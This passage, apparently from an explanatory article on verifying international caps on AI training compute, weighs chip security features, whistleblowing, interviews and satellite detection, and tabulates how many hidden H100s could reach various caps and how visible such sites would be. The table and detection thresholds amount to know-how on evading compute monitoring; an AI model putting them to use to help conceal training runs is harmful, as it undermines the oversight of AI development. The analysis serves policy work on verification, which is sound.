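Features built into the chips could also help with verification. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could keep a record of what the chip does. Confidential Computing, a related feature, lets an inspector run an agreed test on a company's model without seeing the model, and lets the company confirm that the test did nothing else. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology non-profit.

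These security features show most directly what a chip is doing and best address companies' fear of theft. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the present versions, and states may distrust the manufacturer. China has little reason to trust a security feature that an American company designed, and the United States would view one from Huawei the same way. Older chips without the features might need replacing.

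Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and a programme to protect and reward whistleblowers could start at once, but it is uncertain how many insiders would speak. If 500 people know about a forbidden run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If a government frightens its staff enough to cut each person's chance to 0.1%, that falls to 39%. Real employees' decisions are also not independent, since they share the same loyalties and fears. Despite its huge staff, the Soviet biological weapons programme lost no senior scientist to the West until Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989.

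Interviews with staff have the same weakness, because their value depends on whether lies can be detected. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent, but they may be unwilling to show their evidence to third countries.

### Hidden data centres and a falling cap

Koopmanschap and Barten consider undeclared data centres the weakest part of any scheme, and the size of the problem depends on the cap. Only four of the eight proposals they compared name a cap, and these range from 10^24 operations, proposed by Scher and colleagues, to 10^27. The table combines their account of what outsiders could see with the chip speed assumed above.

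| Hidden H100s | What outsiders could see | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A huge site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

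Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly the draw of 10,000 H100s, but the evidence is a single study, whose classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Power records cannot distinguish the smaller sites from other businesses, because millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about as much electricity as a site with 100 chips. A government that deliberately hid its chips could conceal larger sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

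If training runs were limited to 10^27 operations, a violator would need a site that satellites can probably find, whereas a run that broke a limit of 10^24 could be finished in ten months inside a shipping container. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit because nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous. They therefore want to control groups of as few as 16 chips, which would take about five years to reach the limit. The limit would already forbid new runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much computing.

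Better algorithms let developers train a model of the same ability with less computing each year, so a cap on training compute meant to prevent a particular danger has to keep falling. Baker and colleagues doubt that any scheme could prevent dangerous models indefinitely. They think verification could instead be used to monitor the newest systems long enough for other countries to prepare defences.

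Koopmanschap and Barten also do not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what other governments would do after detecting a breach. Every method here raises p, but C depends on the response to a breach.
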